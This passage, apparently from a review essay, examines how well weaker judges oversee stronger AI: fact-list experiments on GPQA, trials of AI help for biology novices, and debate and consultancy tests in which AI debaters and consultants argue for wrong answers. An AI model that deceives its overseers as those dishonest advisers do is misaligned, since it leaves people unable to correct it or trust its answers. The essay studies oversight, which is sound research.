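The paper reports two different scores for the trained Qwen without facts, 40.81% in one place and 40.63% in another. It also reports 40.81% as the model's score with facts from its own reasoning. Using the lower figure for the score without facts would change the gains by only 0.2 points.

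The supplied facts came from a much stronger model, while the training was one recipe among many and included a lot of science, so the table doesn't show that Qwen lacks about twice as much knowledge as reasoning. Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size, scored 55.80% without any supplied facts, slightly more than the older Qwen scored with both the facts and the training.

### Do the lists give away the answer?

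A list of facts drawn from a finished solution may reveal the answer. Li and colleagues manually inspected lists from 300 samples of reasoning and judged that none referred to a particular option or gave away any part of the answer.

Each weaker model also received the facts that DeepSeek-R1 had extracted from that model's own reasoning. Qwen's score went from 35.27% to 34.24% and Llama's from 28.13% to 29.06%. These small changes are good evidence that DeepSeek-R1 did not add its own knowledge while extracting the facts. They are not evidence against leaked answers, because a list that revealed Qwen's own answer would lead Qwen to repeat it, leaving its score unchanged.

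One of the paper's example questions describes a therapy that makes cells skip a faulty section of a gene, and asks which of four structures plays no part in it. The last item in the list from Qwen's reasoning is that the process does not involve R-loops, which is one of the options. DeepSeek-R1's list is less direct. It includes the facts that R-loops are not directly involved in this kind of splicing and that another option, the polyA tail, is unrelated to exon skipping. With this list, someone who knew no biology could rule out the other two options and have an even chance of being right.

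A single example doesn't show how common this is. But if the lists cut four options to two on a quarter of the questions where Qwen would otherwise guess, that alone would add about 5 points, nearly half of the gain from facts.

### A strong solver chose the facts

Even a list of facts that doesn't leak the answer shows which facts DeepSeek-R1 selected as relevant. The biologist with the puck question didn't know which facts were relevant, and a list from a correct solution would have identified them.

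Ordinary search is a useful comparison because the information it supplies wasn't chosen by someone who had already solved the problem. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave the same Llama model passages from a library of 380 billion words or from Google results, after removing text that closely matched the test questions.

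| What Llama 3.1 8B received | GPQA accuracy without it | GPQA accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from the library | 29.9% | 32.4% |
| Google results | 29.9% | 31.9% |
| Google results, PDFs only | 29.9% | 34.6% |
| Facts from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 28.1% | 43.6% |

The facts from DeepSeek-R1 helped more than three times as much as the best search results. Selection is one possible reason, but the search may also have missed the necessary facts altogether, and a few raw passages are probably harder for a small model to use than a tidy list.

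Lyu and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to isolating the effect of passage selection. From 100 passages that a search had already found, they picked the three that most increased the model's probability of giving the right answer. Across several general question sets, which did not include GPQA, average accuracy was 55.0% without passages, 63.0% with their best ordinary method and 71.2% with the passages picked this way. The search had evidently found useful passages, but picking them out required knowing the answer. Some of those passages may have contained the answer itself, so 71.2% is an optimistic estimate of what good selection can achieve.

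To test their lists of facts, Li and colleagues mixed the facts for each MMLU-Pro question with facts from five other questions in the same subject and shuffled them. MMLU-Pro is a broad set of exam questions with up to ten options each. Qwen's gain fell from 9.8 points to 5.9, and Llama's from 12.8 to 10.4. A Llama trained only on mathematical reasoning lost more than half of its gain, which fell from 9.4 points to 3.6.

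They take the remaining gains as evidence that the lists provide general knowledge rather than the steps of a particular solution. That is reasonable, but every list still contained the right facts, which made up about a sixth of it. A textbook chapter would contain many more irrelevant facts. If such mild dilution can remove between a fifth and three fifths of the benefit, much of the benefit probably came from the models not having to work out which facts they needed.

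The researchers also had two other models extract the facts. Depending on the extractor, Qwen's gain on GPQA ranged from 8.5 to 13.0 points. But all the extractors worked from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the comparison tests the effect of how they worded and summarised the facts, not of how DeepSeek-R1 chose them.

### Facts the models already knew

A supplied fact can teach a model something new or remind it of something it learned in training. To find out which, Li and colleagues took facts from the reasoning of models they had trained only on mathematics and turned them into quiz questions, each with four to six wrong answers. On facts used for GPQA, the original Qwen got 72.3% of the quiz right and the mathematics-trained version 73.0%. For Llama, the scores were 70.9% and 68.9%. The training had apparently taught the models no new science.

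The facts still helped the original Qwen, which scored 59.0% on MMLU-Pro with a list from its own reasoning and 63.7% with one from the mathematics-trained version. While reasoning, it had failed to recall many of the facts it could recognise in a quiz.

A good part of the gain from DeepSeek-R1's lists might therefore also come from reminding the small models of facts they had already learned. The quiz can't confirm this, because it covered facts from the mathematics-trained models, and DeepSeek-R1's lists may contain more facts that the small models never learned.

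Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish facts that 13 models lacked from facts they stored but could not recall. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the text that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer questions about it in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

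GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Small models more often had not stored the facts at all. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, lacked 85% of the facts, and the largest, with 27 billion, lacked 23%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B are between these two in size, so their mix of missing and unrecalled facts probably differs from that of a leading model.

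By reasoning before answering, reasoning models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of those they had not stored. None of the questions required several steps of inference, so the extra reasoning seems to have worked mainly by helping the models recall stored facts. A model that does better after thinking longer may therefore have needed to recall a fact rather than make an inference.

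### Where longer reasoning helps

This complicates attempts to pick out questions that test reasoning alone. Li and colleagues assembled SciReas, a collection of 15,567 questions from ten science question sets, and gave them to OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini at low and high reasoning effort. They kept the questions that at least one model got wrong at low effort and right at high effort. These 1,260 questions make up SciReas-Pro. They argue that a model has the same knowledge at both settings, so the improvement must come from reasoning.

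The researchers read 80 of the low-effort failures and attributed about 90% of them to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge. But when a short answer leaves out a fact, a reader can't easily tell whether the model skipped a step or failed to recall the fact. The selection also includes some lucky guesses, because a model that gets a question wrong once may get it right on a second attempt even without extra effort.

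Only 41 of GPQA's 448 questions made it into SciReas-Pro, and most of these were about chemistry.

| Field | GPQA questions | In SciReas-Pro | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 183 | 31 | 17% |
| Physics | 187 | 8 | 4% |
| Biology | 78 | 2 | 3% |

This seems to conflict with the large advantage in physics that Balachandran and colleagues found for reasoning models. But they also found that these models wrote the most on chemistry questions and were still less accurate there than in physics. They interpreted the extra length as a sign of difficulty rather than progress.

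The two results are compatible if most of the physics questions need only moderate reasoning. Models would then solve them even at low effort, leaving few for high effort to add. In chemistry, models failed more questions at low effort, and o3-mini and o4-mini solved some of these by reasoning longer. So the chemistry questions can't depend on missing facts alone, although some of the gains may have come from luck or better recall.

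Reasoning skill also transfers better to some kinds of questions than to others. SciReas-Pro has 88 questions that involve no numbers. The original Qwen got 12.5% of them right, the mathematics-trained version 13.6% and a version trained on science 23.9%. These figures are rough because there are so few questions, but they suggest that training on mathematics helps little with non-numerical questions, such as how a reaction proceeds.

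### When thinking again doesn't help

In a September 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues studied the moment when a model's reasoning goes wrong and distinguished two kinds of failure. In an execution bottleneck, the model could still reach the right answer by itself but doesn't do so reliably. In a knowledge bottleneck, the model needs outside information because further thinking is not enough.

To tell these apart, they stopped failed attempts partway through and had the model continue eight times from the same point. They counted the failure as an execution bottleneck if at least one continuation succeeded, and as a knowledge bottleneck if none did. They used competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond, with Diamond's answer options removed. Removing the options makes a success much more informative, because eight random guesses among four options would very likely include the right one.

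At the point where they had stopped the model, they then added a prompt to reconsider (such as "Wait, let me double-check"), a relevant hint, or a hint for an unrelated problem. In knowledge bottlenecks, relevant hints helped much more than prompts to reconsider, and unrelated hints hardly helped. Knowledge bottlenecks were much more common in science than in mathematics.

The label "knowledge bottleneck" should not be taken too literally, because it depends partly on how many attempts the model gets. In a separate check, 76 points produced no successes in eight continuations, but 28 of them produced at least one in 64 continuations.

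Like the lists in KRUX, the hints may also supply reasoning along with facts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved each problem before writing its hint, and for mathematical problems it described the key strategy instead of supplying a fact. A model that succeeds only with the hint may therefore have been missing that reasoning.

Another experiment in the paper avoids this problem by having the weaker model, Qwen3-4B, choose what to ask. It could send short questions to stronger models, which did not see the original problem and were instructed to reply only with relevant knowledge. The test used the 80 Diamond questions that were hardest for Qwen3-4B.

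| Model | Accuracy in a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-4B with helpers | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-4B trained to use helpers | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest helper, alone | 60.9% |

A model that had to work out what to ask gained only limited benefit from a helper that could solve most of these problems by itself. Training more than doubled the benefit of helpers. A similar amount of training without helpers left the score at 7.6%, so better reasoning alone does not explain the improvement.

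One success shows that asking a good question requires a reason to suspect a mistake. The trained model was calculating the force of the wind on an antenna and got a suspiciously small result. It requested the drag formula for a cylinder, the answer gave the relevant area as diameter times length, and the model corrected its mistake. The cell biologist with the puck question would have had no such reason for suspicion, because 9.6 J looked plausible.

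### From small models to scientists

The original Qwen scored about as well on GPQA as the human non-experts (35% against 34%), but probably for different reasons. Qwen was trained on a lot of science but reasoned poorly, while a physicist answering a biology question reasons well but may never have seen the relevant terms.

The models that Li and colleagues trained only on mathematics are the best stand-ins for such a physicist. Giving them the missing facts raised their GPQA scores from 39.5% to 53.5% for Qwen and from 36.2% to 53.8% for Llama. With the same facts, the models that had also trained on science reached 54.5% and 54.7%, so reasoning skill from another field helped nearly as much as training that included science.

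These two models also gained 14.1 and 17.6 points from the facts, slightly more than the original ones did. Lee and colleagues found that larger models make better use of hints. Both results suggest that a scientist would get more out of a good list of facts than a small model does. A scientist would probably also be better at spotting which options the list rules out, which would raise the score without improving understanding.

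But non-experts might also gain less than the models did. One sentence about R-loops may be enough for a model to recall related material from its training, while a physicist would have to learn from that sentence what an R-loop is. The non-experts had also spent half an hour on the web before answering, so some of the listed facts would already be familiar to them, whereas the models in KRUX had no web access. Lyu and colleagues found that web search raised the score of QwQ-32B, a mid-sized reasoning model, from 58.1% to 63.1% on Diamond.

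If the non-experts gained the same 12 to 15 points as the original small models, they would reach 46–49% and close 39–50% of the gap between them and the experts. The true figure could well be higher or lower, and it would still be only an upper limit on what better search could give them.

An overseer also needs to notice when the model that supplied the facts is wrong. DeepSeek-R1 scored 72–73% on Diamond in Balachandran and colleagues' tests, so a fair number of KRUX's lists probably come from reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. If weaker models do better with those lists than without them, the facts have improved their judgement. But at least part of the gain in KRUX came from adopting DeepSeek-R1's answers if those lists make the weaker models do worse.

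## Trials of novices with web search, AI help and laboratory work

People can use outside help in ways that a small model can't, such as looking up an unfamiliar term, comparing several sources and spending an afternoon on one question. Two trials published in February 2026 tested how much AI models help novices in biology. The models made a large difference to the novices' answers to written questions, but no clear difference to their overall success in a laboratory.

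The two trials differ in more than whether the work was hands-on, so they don't establish that novices can get written expertise from text but not hands-on skill. That conclusion would be fairly good news for oversight, since overseers mostly read and judge text, but neither trial directly measured what an overseer does.

### Putting bench experience into questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is a written test meant to measure practical know-how. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 expert virologists helped develop its 322 multiple-choice questions, many of which include images. Many questions come from obscure practical problems the experts had met in their own experiments, and the test's makers wanted them to be hard to Google. A typical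 question describes a problem with an experiment and calls for the judgement of someone who has seen such problems before.

Experts then tried questions from their own subfields that they had not written or reviewed. They got only about 22% right, partly because each question lists several statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it includes all the true ones and none of the false ones. If a question has five statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, they will get the whole question right 22% of the time. Someone who guesses on all five will be right about 3% of the time.

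The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues, as they might in a real laboratory. Some of their mistakes may be reasonable disagreements, because advice based on one laboratory's experience doesn't always hold in another.

GPT-4o outscored 53% of the experts on the test, and o3 outscored 95%. AI Frontiers therefore treats the test as a reasonable proxy for useful ability in virology, but the test does not measure what a novice can do with a model's help.

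### Novices at a screen

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices work from eight sets of biology questions and tasks, including the VCT. All of it could be done at a computer.

One cohort of ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the shorter questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. A second cohort of 47 people, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did the coding and other long tasks. Each of them usually did one task, either with AI or without.

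People without AI could search the web but had to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI answers. People with AI could choose among several leading models of mid-2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had 90 minutes for each VCT question and up to 13 hours for the longest task. They gave their best answer so far every 30 minutes and could stop when they were no longer making progress.

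After statistical adjustment, AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4.

On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the web alone and 27.7% with AI. In the example with five statements, a score of 5.1% corresponds to judging each statement correctly 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A score of 27.7% corresponds to 77%, slightly above the experts' 74%.

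The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On the fourth, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 25.3% and experts scored 32.5%. These comparisons favour the novices, who had AI and, in some cases, at least three times as long. They show that a novice with AI can match an expert working quickly without it, but not that the novice has acquired the expert's knowledge.

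More time on the web barely helped novices without AI, who scored about the same at each checkpoint, while the scores of novices with AI rose on most sets. If those without AI had lacked only facts that patient searching would turn up, their scores should have risen too. However, these novices had much less scientific training than the people who tried GPQA, so they may have struggled more to choose search terms or understand what they found.

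AI access made no significant difference on one long written task. Participants scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. For this task, unlike the rest of the trial, everyone was given the published paper it was based on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants therefore had to interpret information rather than search for it. If so, much of AI's help on other tasks may have been in supplying the right source material.

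That comes close to testing whether supplying the missing facts helps, but the evidence is weak. Only about 15 people did the task, their instructions accidentally left out a required part, and nobody tried it without the paper, so we don't know how much the paper helped.

The trial also has broader limitations. Ten people supplied all the answers to the shorter questions, and some participants had experience of testing AI models. Everyone knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Most of those answering the shorter questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist with a difficult question.

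### Why people did worse than their AI advisers

The novices often scored lower than the models did by themselves.

| Question set | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

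Participants seem to have added something of their own on Humanity's Last Exam, but the result is thin evidence that people and models do better together. This part of the trial used 18 questions with one participant for each, so a score of 27.8% would be five correct answers. Some participants also found the questions posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on this set early.

On the other sets, novices might never have obtained the model's best answer, perhaps because they wrote a vague prompt or chose a weaker model. They might also have seen the right answer and rejected it, or received conflicting answers from several models and chosen the wrong one.

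There are signs of all three problems. Zhang and colleagues found from participants' written comments that 83% of those with AI had tried to check its output and 52% had expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better, which suggests that people discarded some good advice. These findings don't show how much each problem contributed. The researchers logged almost all the conversations with the models, so it should be possible to count how often a novice saw the right answer but submitted a different one.

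Accuracy figures can also hide good oversight. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions, and an overseer can tell exactly which answers are wrong but doesn't know the right ones. If rejected answers count as wrong, she scores 60%, the same as someone who copied all the model's answers, even though she could stop every piece of bad advice.

If a person with AI help scores below the model alone, they must have either failed to get some right answers from the model or rejected them. But the score doesn't measure how many wrong answers the person accepted, which is usually the more dangerous mistake for an overseer.

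The participants' confidence is better evidence of this. When people with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people with the web alone. If an overseer approved only answers they felt certain about, more than half of those answers would be wrong.

The strict scoring makes this look somewhat worse than it is, because an answer with one mistake among five statements counts as wrong. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better with AI. But people with AI reported confidence of 90% or more much more often, so they would have approved more answers.

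Zhang and colleagues worry that people will rely too little on AI as it outperforms them on more tasks. Relying on it more makes sense for someone who wants correct answers from a well-meaning model, but it defeats the purpose of oversight, because a person who has learned to defer will also accept a deceptive model's answers.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Half studied biological subjects. After giving the participants a four-hour course on using AI models, the researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the web alone and 77 to use the web and AI.

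The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a goal for each of five tasks, but no instructions on how to reach it. They had to work out what materials to use, and could try each task as often as they liked. The people who measured the results did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was success in all three core tasks. Five people managed this with the web alone and four with AI.

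| Outcome | Web alone | Web and AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 |

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, one of the core tasks. People with AI also succeeded about six days earlier on average. But the P values are one-sided, meaning they count only evidence in favour of AI, and the researchers did not correct them for testing several tasks. The P value of 0.025 also comes from an analysis that leaves out people who attended too few sessions, so it does not compare the full randomised groups.

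Other results showed weaker signs of benefit. The group with AI had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI would make success on a similar task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, which organised the trial, reaches a similar conclusion in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* It rules out a large effect with some confidence but sees hints of modest help, including with tasks that involve tacit knowledge.

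The trial found no significant difference in the core tasks, but so few people succeeded that it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 skilled forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. These groups had also expected more than was found. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts came to 12% without AI and 27% with it.

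Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This makes sense for work that requires sterile technique or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, since these skills are easier to show in a video than to describe in text. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less than they had believed, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

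### Was the problem the hands or the advice?

The preference for videos and the small effect of AI fit the idea that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot study, also distinguishes gaining knowledge from gaining practical ability. It treats practical help as a test of whether AI can reproduce tacit knowledge.

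But the pattern of successes doesn't fit this idea well. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices with only the web succeeded, and AI appeared to help most with this task. Only 18% without AI and 16% with it completed another core task, where much of the difficulty was in planning the work on a computer.

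Reasoning ability also seems to have mattered. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had about 1.9 times the odds of success in growing cells, which suggests that some of what looked like manual skill was the ability to work out what had gone wrong. Earlier experience in biology made no measurable difference, but nobody had much of it, so this can't show that practice is unimportant.

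The planning step gives the most direct evidence about the advice. Before they started, participants had to choose a suitable method and pick the right materials from a list. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials requested the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task. It looked as if most of them had a good plan but failed to carry it out.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the participants' notebooks and found a different explanation. Many participants had requested both correct and incorrect materials, then used the incorrect ones. In their last attempt, only 33 of the 60 used the right materials, and only 29 also used the right method. The models had often given them wrong advice about this step, which required no laboratory skill.

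This changes the estimate of how hard the physical work was. The success rate among people with a workable plan was 21% if 56 people had one, but 41% if only 29 did. People who planned correctly were probably more capable in other ways too, so the others might have done worse than 41% with the same plan. The recount also covers only the group with AI, and the other group may have made just as many planning mistakes.

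Poor prompting is another possible explanation. Four hours of training may not be enough, and 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although some of the work required judging by eye. People who used the models more or uploaded more images did not do significantly better at growing cells, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the amount of use is a poor measure of its quality. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handle poor prompts much better than mid-2025 models did, and that newer models no longer make several of the serious mistakes. The same novices might therefore get more help today, though nobody can tell how much from old conversations alone.

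Apart from the manual work, the trials also differed in who defined the problem. In the written trial, experts had described each problem in technical terms and listed the possible answers, so a novice could paste the question into a model without understanding it. In the laboratory, the novices had to notice a problem and decide what to ask. Hong and colleagues point out that tests such as the VCT rely on questions written by experts, while novices may not know which follow-up questions to ask.

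The cell biologist had the same difficulty with the puck and the rod, when she searched for the wrong principle. This difficulty could explain much of the contrast between the trials, even if manual skill played no part. Whoever wrote the written questions had already decided which details mattered, so novices needed less expertise of their own to answer them.

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing who does each part of the work. In one version, a trained technician would carry out each novice's plan exactly as written. If most plans succeeded, the novices had lacked laboratory skill, whereas if most failed, the plans were at fault. In another version, an expert would write the novices' questions to the AI but give no answers. A large improvement would show that the novices' main problem was not knowing what to ask.

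Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that people use "tacit knowledge" as an umbrella term for any know-how an experiment requires. The notebooks partly support this objection, since a good part of what looked like missing skill was a wrong choice on a computer. But hands-on skill may still matter, because 17 of the 29 participants failed even with the right materials and the right method. SecureBio staff helped to create the VCT and took part in the written trial, the check of the notebooks and the essay by Jia and colleagues, so these sources are not independent.

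### Doing a task and judging an answer about it

Neither trial asked people to judge someone else's answer, which is an overseer's job. The son who asks about ibuprofen needs to decide whether to believe the model's answer, but he doesn't need to know how to treat kidney disease.

How well people answer written questions about a task can differ from how well they do it. With AI, novices who had mostly studied the arts and social sciences outscored virologists on the VCT, but few people would expect them to do better than those virologists in a laboratory. The novices' scores reflect what they could get from the models, and the written test doesn't measure a large part of the virologists' ability.

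Judging a written laboratory plan can be easier than carrying it out. Judging doesn't require manual skill, and a person who has never grown cells might still notice that two steps contradict each other. Reading a plan is also much faster than doing the work, so an overseer can compare several plans.

People who carry out advice can see whether it works, while people who only read it cannot. If the advice on growing cells is bad, the cells die, and the novice can ask again and try something else. In the laboratory trial, novices who succeeded with AI needed a median of three attempts, and those who succeeded without it needed four. Trial and error can make up for a novice's inability to judge advice on paper. An overseer who must approve an answer before anyone acts on it doesn't get this feedback.

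Feedback from failed experiments also has limits. After up to eight weeks, 27 of the 60 participants who had reached the planning step were still using the wrong materials in their final attempt. They could tell from a failure that something was wrong, but not whether the plan or their technique was at fault. Those who expected to make mistakes by hand may also have been less likely to suspect that the model had given them bad advice.

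The researchers had trouble spotting bad advice too. Although they knew the correct answer, they counted 56 good choices of materials in their original analysis, where the notebooks later showed 33. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists finding the models' wrong advice in hundreds of pages as one of the open problems for such trials.

Researchers could measure judging by itself by showing novices a mix of right and wrong answers from AI models and asking them only to accept or reject each one. They would count accepted wrong answers and rejected right answers separately. With VCT questions, the experiment could also include virologists, to see whether years of laboratory work help people to recognise bad advice or only to manage without advice.

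## Oversight experiments with weaker AI models as judges

Most tests of debate and consultancy use a weaker AI model as the judge instead of a person, which makes large experiments affordable. Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to AI models for one study, far more than any panel of scientists could have worked through. But the results apply to human overseers only if the weaker model has roughly the same gaps as those people would.

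### A story the judge cannot read

In the early experiments, the judge lacked the text that the questions were about. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues took questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one for each. Two copies of an AI model read the story and debated for three rounds. Software marked every quotation that matched the story word for word, and the judge was told to trust only those.

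The strongest AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was the same model as the debaters, so the story was all it lacked.

| What the AI judge had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% |
| A consultant, who defended the wrong answer half of the time | 54% |
| A debate | 76% |
| The whole story | 92.5% |

Debate closed about 63% of the gap between judging with no help and judging after reading the story, while consultancy closed about 13%. Debate helped weaker judges much less, with only a slight gain for Claude 2.1 and no clear benefit for GPT-3.5. Even a judge who lacks only facts must therefore reason fairly well to use them.

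Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judge more accurate in debates, because the side with the right answer gained more from the added skill, but less accurate with consultants. A consultant who always persuaded the judge would leave it at 50% accuracy, since half of the assigned answers are wrong. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training debaters to win debates about hidden stories raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

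The software that checked quotations may account for much of debate's success. Kenton and colleagues point out that, in one of Khan's comparisons, judges did better with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. Extra rounds didn't help either, although debaters should be most useful when they can answer each other. Khan and colleagues accept that their results hold only where debaters can supply verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and the judge couldn't tell.

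These experiments therefore show that a capable judge can use well-chosen evidence from a source it trusts, but someone stuck on a GPQA question rarely has a single source that answers it.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on other kinds of gap. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and reduced every question to two options.

- Three tasks hid a text from the judge: QuALITY, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a version of GPQA.
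- Five tasks hid nothing: ordinary GPQA, the broad exam questions of MMLU, school arithmetic, logic puzzles, and questions that tempt AI models to repeat common falsehoods.
- One task used college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Only the last of these could judge questions with images.

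Debate beat assigned consultancy in all three groups. Kenton and colleagues consider this a low bar, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Beating the judge's unaided answers is harder, and debate's results on that comparison varied across the groups.

| Judge | Hidden text: debate compared with no help | Nothing hidden, text only: debate compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
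| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (P = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (P = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When the judges couldn't see the text, debate helped all but the weakest of the four. But all four did better when they could read the text themselves, so debate was a poor substitute for giving them the text.

When nothing was hidden from the judges, debate helped only GPT-3.5. That result is weak evidence on its own, because at least one of four independent comparisons would reach P = 0.037 by chance about 14% of the time. The results for the weakest and strongest judges are also less informative. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so there was no difference in ability for debate to make up for. On the questions with images, where Gemini Pro 1.5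 was the only judge, debate made no significant difference.

Debate's weak results may be due to how developers train models, which is mostly to answer questions directly and hardly ever to judge arguments. Kenton and colleagues suspect that some training in judging would help. They also note that their debaters had been trained to be honest, which may have made them poor liars. If so, the experiments make debate look better than it would with a skilled deceiver.

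### GPQA with and without an expert's explanation

The most relevant comparison for Google-proof questions is between the two versions of GPQA. One hid nothing from the judges, while the other let only the debaters read and quote an expert's explanation of the right answer.

The hidden explanation turns a hard science question into something like the QuALITY task, because the judge's lack of knowledge, reasoning and perhaps judgement becomes a lack of access to one document. In the puck and rod question, the explanation would contain the sentence that a free rod also spins, and probably the line that subtracts 2.4 J and 3.6 J from 12 J. An honest debater could quote both. The cell biologist would then need no feel for collisions and hardly any physics, since she would know that an expert had written the words.

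Even if debate helped judges much more with the explanation than without it, comparing the two tasks wouldn't show that debate can make up for missing facts but not for missing reasoning, because the explanation changes too much at once.

The explanation gives the debaters information they might otherwise lack. Without it, the debater defending 6.0 J may be unable to explain why that answer is right, and the judge gets two weak arguments. A better result with the explanation could therefore come entirely from better debaters.

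The explanation also favors one debater, because both read the same expert, who supports only one of them. The debater defending 9.6 J can quote only fragments out of context, whereas in a real dispute about physics that debater could quote the genuine formula for a rod hit in the middle. The judge can also confirm quotations in only one of the two versions, so part of any difference between them would come from the checking software.

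A fairer experiment would give the dishonest debater an equally detailed explanation of the wrong answer. Another useful version would let both debaters study the expert's explanation but not quote it. They would know as much as before, but the judge would have to evaluate their arguments without a trusted text.

Kenton and colleagues plot the two GPQA tasks separately but test for significant differences only within the three groups of tasks. Even with a separate test, a modest effect on GPQA would be hard to detect, because a score near 60% on 128 questions has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The grouped results fit the view that debate works mainly by passing on hidden information. But they don't isolate debate's effect on Google-proof questions, because one of the two groups that include GPQA also contains school arithmetic and the other contains questions on Wikipedia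 articles.

When Kenton and colleagues replaced weak debaters with stronger ones, the judge's accuracy rose more clearly on tasks with a text hidden from the judge than on tasks without one. They suggest that a judge who can't see the evidence depends more on what the debaters choose to show than a judge who can see everything and already has an opinion.

### Right arguments that the judge ignored

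A judge can choose the wrong answer even when the honest debater argues well. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles that give a few rules and facts (for example, "Fae is a cat") and ask what follows. In 11 of those, the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge still sided with the opponent.

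This is almost purely a reasoning gap, since the puzzle contains every fact the judge needs. The debate had narrowed the dispute to one step, as it should in theory, but the judge got that step wrong.

The other 12 debates were about common falsehoods, and the mistakes there were more varied. Half of them came from ambiguous questions, which the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer. Only one dispute required looking something up. Twenty-four failures by one judge are too few for reliable proportions, but they suggest a lack of facts was not this judge's main problem.

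Asking the judges to reason in writing before the verdict either left their accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the weaker judges trusted their own poor reasoning over the better reasoning in the debate.

Weak judges were also too willing to believe a lone adviser. In open consultancy, where advisers choose which answer to defend, the advisers chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text and 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden. Judges believed advisers about as readily when the advisers were wrong as when they were right. Adding an opposing debater made judges much better at noticing wrong choices, but also made them reject more of the right ones.

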